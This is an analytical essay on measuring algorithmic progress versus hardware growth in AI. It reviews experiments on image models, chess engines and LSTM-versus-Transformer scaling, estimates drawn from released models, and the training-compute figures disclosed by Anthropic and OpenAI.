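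GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest training runs now use more than 300 times as much. The resulting systems can complete software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they learned to use language without anyone first working out how a mouse learns. This is strong evidence against lsusr's view that existing approaches could produce little further progress. However, the effect of hardware is hard to isolate because developers improved their methods at the same time. A model with GPT-3's exact design and 300 times the compute would probably have done worse than these systems.

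## Experiments that separate algorithms from hardware

An experiment can separate the effects of algorithms and hardware by holding one of them fixed. Researchers have run old and new programs on the same computer, tested a modern program at the speed of an old computer, and retrained several generations of neural networks until they reached the same score.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

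Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did the retraining experiment that Cotra later used as her main source on algorithms. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and the right label was among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown took about a dozen later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet:

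training compute = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

EfficientNet-b0, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed eleven times fewer passes, so it needed 4.3 times less compute overall.

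A 44-fold reduction over seven years corresponds to the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from, or an improvement of about 1.7× a year (2^(12/16) ≈ 1.68). Over the same period, chips that doubled in efficiency every two years, the original pace of Moore's law, would have improved 11-fold. Better algorithms therefore did more than better chips to make this result easier to achieve.

The 44-fold figure depends partly on arbitrary details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for the size of adjustments during training, which hardly changed the networks' final accuracy but often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The pace also varied between tasks. In machine translation, the compute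 needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years.

Hernandez and Brown then compared these gains with the growth of the largest training runs, which used 300,000 times more compute in 2018 than in 2012. Efficiency on the image task had improved 25-fold by 2018, so effective compute had grown by a factor of about 300,000 × 25, or 7.5 million. On a log scale, compute accounts for 80% of that growth and algorithms for 20%. At the pace of Moore's law, chips would have improved only eightfold in those six years, so most of the 300,000-fold increase came from spending more money and running more chips at once.

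### Solvers, simulations and games

Researchers had also compared software with hardware in older areas of computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked at logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, planning problems and machine learning. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total.

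Grace got most of her figures by subtraction. In chess, for example, programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. She estimated how many of those points faster computers would have added and attributed the rest, about half, to software. The method works badly when nobody knows what gains faster hardware alone would have produced. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power grew ten-thousand-fold, and she couldn't tell how many of the added digits were due to hardware.

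Some of the data did come from fixed hardware. In competitions for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, programs look for a combination of true and false values that meets a long list of logical conditions. These programs improved by only 5% to 15% a year. Programs for mixed-integer programming, which covers problems such as deciding how many trucks to send on each route, roughly doubled in speed each year. Hernandez and Brown describe a test of such programs on 1,892 problems, in which speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The total gain was more than 500,000×, compared with about 1,500× from Moore's law. However, the chief executive of a company that sells one of the programs designed the test.

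Grace warned that her examples probably overstated typical progress, because people write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and fields where progress is easy to measure may also improve faster. She therefore trusted competitions more than surveys of problems chosen in hindsight.

Researchers later tested SAT programs by running old and new ones on both old and new computers. Software and hardware had contributed about equally to progress since 2000, with software slightly ahead because new programs on old computers beat old programs on new computers.

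Chess enthusiasts have made similar comparisons. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play as well on a 1994 desktop with a 486 processor as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov in 1997. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 was rated 3,400 under tournament conditions and about 3,000 when limited to the computing power of a 1997 desktop. Better software was therefore equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. A contributor to the computer-chess forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* estimated a similar rating, 2,900 to 2,950, for a later version on a 75 MHz Pentium.

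The reverse experiment was less successful. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a match on a modern computer between Stockfish and Rebel 6, a program from the era of the 486. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which makes it impossible to calculate the gap exactly. We can still work out a rough minimum. In the Elo rating system, the expected score of a player rated *d* points below an opponent is:

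expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

If Rebel had a 0.3% chance of winning each game, it would lose all 1,000 games about 5% of the time. Ignoring draws, a 0.3% score corresponds to a gap of about 1,000 Elo points, so the real gap is probably at least that large. Faster hardware couldn't make up for the old program's weaknesses.

These tests show that computer chess in 1994 had a hardware overhang, but not that anyone could have written Stockfish then. Its programmers refined it with the help of much faster computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do, so the advantage of their newer algorithm depends on the computer that runs it. Experiments with language models suggest that the advantage of newer algorithms can also depend on the computing power used in training.

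### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

An earlier analysis of published language models estimated that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

Researchers began with a small, modern language model of 3.6 million parameters and undid its improvements one at a time. For each one, they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss, or how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

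| Improvement | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Moving the step that keeps the model's internal numbers in range | 1.87× |
| A better rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.87× |
| A better way to represent the order of words | 1.44× |
| A better formula for how units respond to their inputs | 1.17× |
| A better schedule for the size of the adjustments | less than 1.05× |

The gains overlap, so multiplying them exaggerates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four changes at once, efficiency fell by 1.33×, whereas multiplying the losses from undoing each change separately predicted a fall of 3.43×. They compared this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably work worse there than in the Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

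The total gain was only 6.3× at about 10¹⁵ FLOP, even including the change from the main design of the early 2010s to the modern one. Other researchers' results suggested another 2× from mixture-of-experts networks, 3× from better data and 1.6× from better ways of dividing text into pieces. Multiplying these gives about 60×, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

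The LSTM ("long short-term memory"), the design of the early 2010s, reads text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary that it updates after each word. If a word near the start of a page matters at the end, the information has to survive hundreds of updates. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a separate record of each earlier word and calculates which ones are relevant to the next word, so it can use a distant word directly.

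Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same collection of web text, at sizes from 1.6 million parameters to 11 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4. Epoch AI places these two measurements at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

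The Transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. We can estimate how fast from the two measurements. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the slope of the line between them is:

log(26 / 6.3) / log(3 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹⁵) = 0.616 / 1.477 ≈ 0.42

A slope of 0.42 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.42, or about 2.6. If the line stays straight, the gain at a training compute of C is:

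gain = 26 × (C / (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42

| Training compute | Efficiency gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3× (measured) |
| 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26× (measured) |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 110× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | about 800× |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 14,000× |

Gundlach and colleagues' own extrapolation is just over 20,000× at about 10²³ FLOP, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks that they took from other studies. The two results have the same order of magnitude.

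The gain grows because the two designs learn at different rates as compute increases. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a minimum. The excess over that minimum is roughly proportional to C^(−b), where C is compute and a larger *b* means faster improvement. In a later version of the paper, *b* is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or 1.39. The efficiency gain, which is the ratio between them, therefore grows with a slope of 0.39, close to the 0.42 from the two measurements.

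Most changes didn't have this effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer that lacked the main improvements made after 2017. It was less efficient than the modern one by about the same factor at every size they tested.

### Balancing model size and data

The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so the same compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With 100 times as much compute, a developer should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. They demonstrated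 this with a model called Chinchilla.

Gundlach and colleagues used a formula to calculate the gain from this rebalancing and did not train models to test it. Under Kaplan's rule, models get further from the best balance as they grow, so rebalancing helps more at larger scales.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (largest runs of 2023) | Gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP (largest runs of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
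| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 725× | 846× |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | almost 10× |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | about 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

(The largest runs here follow a trend line that Epoch AI fitted to notable models. The biggest individual runs used more.)

On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 91% of the total in 2025. The total for 2023 is within a factor of about three of the 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues were trying to explain. If they are right, most of the apparently steady progress from new algorithms came from a few old ones, whose benefit grew as developers used them with more compute.

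### Dividing the credit

When the gain from a better algorithm depends on scale, there is no single way to divide the credit between hardware and algorithms. The two measurements of the LSTM and the Transformer show this. The table gives effective compute, which is the compute an LSTM would need to get the same result, in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 30 |
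| Transformer | 6.3 | 780 |

Going from the top left to the bottom right raises effective compute 780-fold. If the developer adds compute first, it contributes 30× and the Transformer then contributes 26×, or 49% of the total on a log scale. If the developer switches to the Transformer first, the Transformer contributes only 6.3×, or 28%, and compute contributes the rest. The shares now depend on the order even on a log scale, because about a fifth of the progress requires both the better algorithm and the extra compute, and can't be attributed to either one alone.

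The same extrapolation shows how little hardware or algorithms would have achieved alone. An LSTM trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP would only match a modern Transformer trained with about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth as much. But inventing the Transformer when researchers were limited to 10¹⁵ FLOP would have brought a useful but hardly revolutionary gain in compute efficiency, about sixfold.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimates to calculate that, if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, algorithmic efficiency would have improved 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold. On a log scale, growth in compute accounted for about half of the gain usually attributed to algorithms. Without that growth, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the improvement would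 have come from the original switch to the Transformer.

The measured pace of progress also depends on which old algorithm researchers use for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year, with more compute each time and no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at a constant 2× relative to an ordinary Transformer.

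This weakens the case for the formula that multiplies training compute by a separate efficiency gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only until a developer lacks the compute to use them. After that, even a very large improvement in algorithms would have no effect without more hardware. The real relationship is probably less extreme, since the Transformer already outperformed the LSTM in the smallest experiments. The paper also treats Gundlach and colleagues' results as conclusive evidence against the simple formula, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from experiments on such small models.

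### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues trained their Transformers with less than 10¹⁸ FLOP and their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, so the 20,000× gain depends on a trend continuing for at least another five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slope changes the gain greatly. With a slope of 0.3 instead of 0.42, the gain at 10²³ FLOP would be about 2,400×, and with 0.5 it would be about 47,000×.

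The estimate of the total gain is unstable. In the later version of the paper, the gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP rose from 6.3× to 7.9×, but the estimate for 2023 fell from 6,930× to 3,360×. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up 88% of the total, so their importance is better established than the size of the gain.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledged that better settings might narrow the gap. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that an updated LSTM, the xLSTM, reaches a lower training loss than a Transformer for the same compute. The thousands-fold gap therefore applies to the LSTM of the early 2010s, and not to every network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary.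 The xLSTM result also means that the Transformer wasn't the only possible way to make good use of large amounts of compute.

The experiment may also have understated the gap because the models read only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, roughly a long paragraph. The Transformer's main advantage is that it can use distant words, so its lead might have been larger with longer passages.

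The experiment mostly excluded two other sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues took their figure for better data from other studies, and they left out post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers use post-training to teach models to work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho of Epoch AI noted that AI improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was a more likely explanation than scale-dependent algorithms, whose gains grow with compute.

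### Larger tests in 2026

No one seems to have repeated the comparison between the original LSTM and the Transformer at a larger scale, but other experiments have tested parts of the argument with more compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which appeared on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experimenters chose one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two. They compared the models' scores on ten sets of fairly easy questions, because models trained on different text can't be compared fairly by their loss on that text.

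Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 design was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the experiment doesn't test the switch from the LSTM. It supports Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the Transformer since then have brought only modest gains in small models. If "algorithms" means everything except compute, most of the algorithmic progress in this experiment came from better training text.

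The gains from data and design overlap more than the article suggests. It treats them as mostly independent because the sum of their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But together they improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× in six years. If their gains in effective compute were independent, they would multiply to 44×. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they multiplied the gains from individual changes to the Transformer.

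Better data may also help large models less than small ones. Small models can store only a limited amount, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, while large models can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the data at all. If so, filtering helps less as scale grows, whereas the Transformer helps more, and small experiments make filtering look more useful than it is at large scale.

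For mixture-of-experts networks, small experiments may have the opposite problem. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that these networks double efficiency at every scale. Forethought points to two studies in which the gain grows with compute, though one estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰. Either result would make scale-dependent changes even more important than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

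Scale-dependent improvements seem to be uncommon. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that most improvements multiply efficiency by a constant, and few make it grow faster with scale. Its experiments used up to 10²⁰ FLOP, at least a hundred times more than Gundlach and colleagues used. The experiments included a method that enlarges a model during training, so that the compute used on the smaller version isn't wasted. The best variant became more useful with scale, but its gain at 10²⁰ FLOP was only 1.55×. A scale-dependent improvement can therefore be small, and the Transformer may have been exceptional.

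Developers now look for this kind of effect before they adopt a change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of training runs of increasing size. The developers first fit a curve to the losses of their existing design:

L = a × C^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the lowest loss the design could ever reach. They then train the altered design at each size and use the curve to calculate how much compute the existing design would need for the same loss. If a change reaches a certain loss with 10²⁰ FLOP, and the curve shows that the old design would need 1.3 × 10²⁰, the gain is 1.3×. The developers keep a change only if it reliably helps at several sizes and doesn't make training unstable or hurt the model's performance on other tests. Testing an idea this way takes a lot of compute.

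## What released models show

The experiments that separate algorithms from hardware are all small. The largest used about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute in today's biggest training runs. Released models provide evidence at full scale, since each one has a release date, test scores and, in many cases, a published or estimated amount of training compute. But developers added compute and improved their methods at the same time, so researchers have to work out afterwards how much each contributed.

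One way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Another is to fit a formula that relates a model's capability to its compute and release date. Both methods suggest that the training compute needed for a given result falls several-fold each year, though the margins of error are very wide.

### Tracking the least compute for a given score

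Aaron Scher used the tracking approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Scher combined scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each of several scores, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. If the line falls from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP over a year, the efficiency gain is 10× a year.

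For models released between 2023 and 2025, the median gain across twelve scores was 16× a year. An average weighted according to Scher's judgment was about 57×, rounded to 60× in the title. Scher expected a gain of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 2× and 200×.

Each line passes through only a few models, so the results vary widely. The gain was 2.1× a year at one score, based on two models released about five weeks apart, and about 30,000× at another. In an even more extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. A more likely explanation is that xAI used more compute than it needed.

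Comparisons over longer periods are less erratic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI compared this improvement with the effect of extra compute on MMLU scores and estimated a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

### Fitting a formula to many models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the other approach. Their first problem was that no single benchmark works for long. Early models get almost everything wrong on a hard test, and recent models get almost everything right on an easy one. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability:

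score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a number *a*, which controls how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores together, so we can compare two models even if they have no benchmark in common. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

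The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of its algorithms and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from groups of models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same methods. They had enough data for three groups, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability (0.168 × ln 10).

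With *k* known, they could subtract the contribution of compute from each model's capability to find *b*. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply training compute by:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

This is the study's estimate of about 6× a year.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 provide a rough check. They are 1.05 units apart, so a developer using GPT-4's methods would have needed about 520 times as much compute (e^(1.05 / 0.168)) to close the gap. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4, so better software accounted for the remaining factor of at least 52 over about 2.4 years, or at least 5× a year.

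The estimate depends heavily on *k*, which comes from just twelve models made by a single company. The gain is about 4× a year with the value from LLaMA 2 (0.20) and about 20× with the value from LLaMA 3.1 (0.12). A smaller *k* means extra compute helps less, so more of the improvement must come from software. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that *k* stays the same as methods change, which rules out scale-dependent improvements such as the switch to the Transformer.

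### Why the estimates disagree

The table includes an earlier study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), whose estimate of 3× a year was the standard figure for some time. The last row is the best guess that Anson Ho, an author of both studies, gave in 2026 after reviewing the evidence for Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Approach | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly a fitted formula | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
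| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted formula | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fitted formula | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute for a given score | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgment | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges overlap so much that the estimates don't clearly contradict one another, and some of the differences come from measuring different things. The 2024 study covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later studies include some of the gains from post-training, but developers publish so little about the compute they use for it that nobody can estimate the trend reliably. Epoch AI lists earlier estimates that individual post-training techniques usually bring gains of 5× to 30×, and that the first reasoning models, which work through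 a problem before answering, brought roughly 10× on difficult science and math questions. These gains are one reason Anson Ho's best guess for all training is above most of the older figures.

Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute other developers need to reproduce a result falls once someone has achieved it. This can be much faster than progress at the frontier, which is how far better methods extend what the leading developers can do. Followers know that the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's output. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to develop a new capability, and a year later a rival reproduces it with 5 × 10²⁴. Catch-up progress is 20× for that year, but the first company's methods may have become only three times as efficient.

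Catch-up figures may also be too high because developers increasingly train models to do well on popular benchmarks, and because the questions leak into training data. Reasoning models can reach a given score with less training compute, but they use more compute each time someone runs them, so the fall in training compute overstates the overall reduction in compute.

A critic objected that two unusual models accounted for most of Scher's result. The critic argued that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look like a great advance. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic conceded the point about the two models, but still thought that a method with results from 2× to 30,000× was unreliable. Their expectations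 were closer than their dispute suggests, since the critic predicted that the compute required for one high score would fall about 13-fold in a year.

Parker Whitfill objected that the 2024 study's fitted formula assumes all developers have equally good software at any given time, when some have better algorithms and data than others. Anson Ho called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, because the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower than the estimate, or substantially faster.

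The error can go either way. Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Over two years, the leading developers increase compute tenfold and scores rise by 20 points, so better software added the other 10 points by making training ten times as efficient. A researcher who doesn't know this tries to estimate the effect of compute by comparing two developers in the same year, one of which uses ten times as much compute as the other.

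| The developer with more compute has | Apparent value of ten times the compute | Points left for software | Estimated efficiency gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good software | 10 points | 10 | 10× (correct) |
| Better software, worth 5 points | 15 points | 5 | about 2× |
| Worse software, costing 5 points | 5 points | 15 | 1,000× |

Ho and colleagues reduced this problem in 2025 by estimating *k* only from models trained with the same methods. To do this, they had to assume that the value of *k* from Meta's models also applies to other developers' models.

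### How much of the growth is due to software

Software's share of the growth in effective compute depends on which of these rates is right. Training compute has grown by about 3.6× a year. If software makes training 3× as efficient each year, its share on a log scale is:

log 3 / (log 3 + log 3.6) = 0.477 / (0.477 + 0.556) ≈ 46%

The same calculation for the other rates gives:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Software's share | Compute's share |
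|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7× | 35% | 65% |
| 3× | 11× | 46% | 54% |
| 6× | 22× | 58% | 42% |
| 10× | 36× | 64% | 36% |
| 50× | 180× | 75% | 25% |

Software contributes more than compute if efficiency improves by more than 3.6× a year, and the estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Under Anson Ho's range of 2× to 50×, software accounts for between about a third and three quarters of the growth. Data on released models are therefore not yet enough to determine which input has contributed more, though they make it unlikely that either accounts for nearly all of the growth.

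The compute trend describes the largest training runs, so the efficiency gain used with it should also describe progress at the frontier. Scher's figures are catch-up rates, so they don't belong in this calculation. They would give software an even larger share, about 68% at 16× a year.

Ho and colleagues' capability scale allows a rough check without a separate estimate of compute growth. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better software provided 0.297 of those units, or 54%. The remaining 0.253 units correspond to compute growing by about 4.5× a year (e^(0.253 / 0.168)), somewhat faster than the measured trend.

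### Better data and distillation

A gain of 10× a year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate training would have become about a million times more efficient between them. Epoch AI points out that the two models don't look different enough to explain such a large gain. Both are Transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and has other refinements.

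Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now clean their text heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully, and add material aimed at the skills they want. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and on practice tasks for their models, and Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

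Some of the largest savings come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Microsoft's Phi models, which Millidge also cites, learned largely from synthetic data, meaning text written by other AI models.

Distillation makes software progress look more independent of hardware than it is. Researchers usually count only the compute spent on a small model, not on the large model it learns from. If a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on a large model and distills it into a small one using 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the measured efficiency gain is about 33×, but the developer could not have trained the small model that way without first training the large one. Distillation also doesn't help a developer go beyond its best model, so it speeds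 up catch-up progress much more than progress at the frontier.

Distillation can't explain everything, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found about 6× a year. Anson Ho thought better data and scale-dependent improvements both mattered, but wasn't sure they accounted for the full amount.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divided the progress into more detailed categories in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected balance between model size and data, have made training less than ten times as efficient, or about 1.3× a year. On a log scale, that is only 11% of a 10× yearly gain. He put other improvements into separate categories:

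- methods that let a model handle much longer texts, which he thought very important but couldn't quantify
- adjustments that make better use of particular chips
- better data, including distillation
- changes that add new abilities, such as working with images or reasoning at length, which an efficiency figure doesn't capture well

Gains from using chips more efficiently are limited, because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak speed. Byrnes suspected that people also count some of these gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, and buying more chips lowers this to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for data from one another. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. Someone who records this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, and also records the full increase in chips as growth in compute, has counted part of the improvement twice.

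Byrnes thought such double counting might explain a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress was running at about 4× a year in 2025. At that rate, seven years of progress would come to about 16,000×, which Byrnes found unbelievable. But Amodei was describing the current rate and thought progress had sped up. Byrnes also acknowledged that he had never trained a language model and that Amodei knew more about it than almost anyone.

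Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a reduction of almost 600×. Byrnes suggested that 6× could have come from cheaper hardware, 5× from core algorithms, 2.5× from better use of chips and 8× from better data, which multiply to 600×. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

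Cheaper hardware and better use of chips lower the cost of each operation but not the number of operations needed. Measured in FLOP, the saving would therefore be only 5 × 8, or 40× in seven years, about 1.7× a year. This is close to the 1.57× a year found in experiments that combined public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Both figures are well below the estimates from released models, which may be partly because they describe small models, which benefit less from scale-dependent improvements. Both also leave out most of the gains from post-training.

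### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

The leading developers usually keep secret how much compute their models used. In late 2026, two of them released some of this information as part of a debate about how to slow AI development if it becomes dangerous.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. On OpenAI's main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that later training brings out abilities the model already has.

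In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. Outside estimates of their compute had usually been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, studies based on such estimates have attributed too much of the progress of recent models to compute.

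His figures also show how much a model can improve after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On Ho and colleagues' scale, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months later, scores 2.22. With unchanged methods, a developer would have needed about 11 times as much training compute to gain that much (e^(0.41 / 0.168)).

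OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. IT之家 reports these figures from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but the reasoning models o1 and o3, which had more reinforcement learning, were more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He is probably right about capability, but OpenAI may also have improved pretraining by reaching the same loss with less compute.

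The improvements in these comparisons may still have depended on extra hardware, since reinforcement learning takes compute too and reasoning models use more of it for every answer. Pretraining has also become important again. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree on why.

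*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the 10²⁶ figure covers all stages of training. The figure applies only to most of the year's Claude models, though, and a reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest ones could still have used more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so other developers may need more compute.

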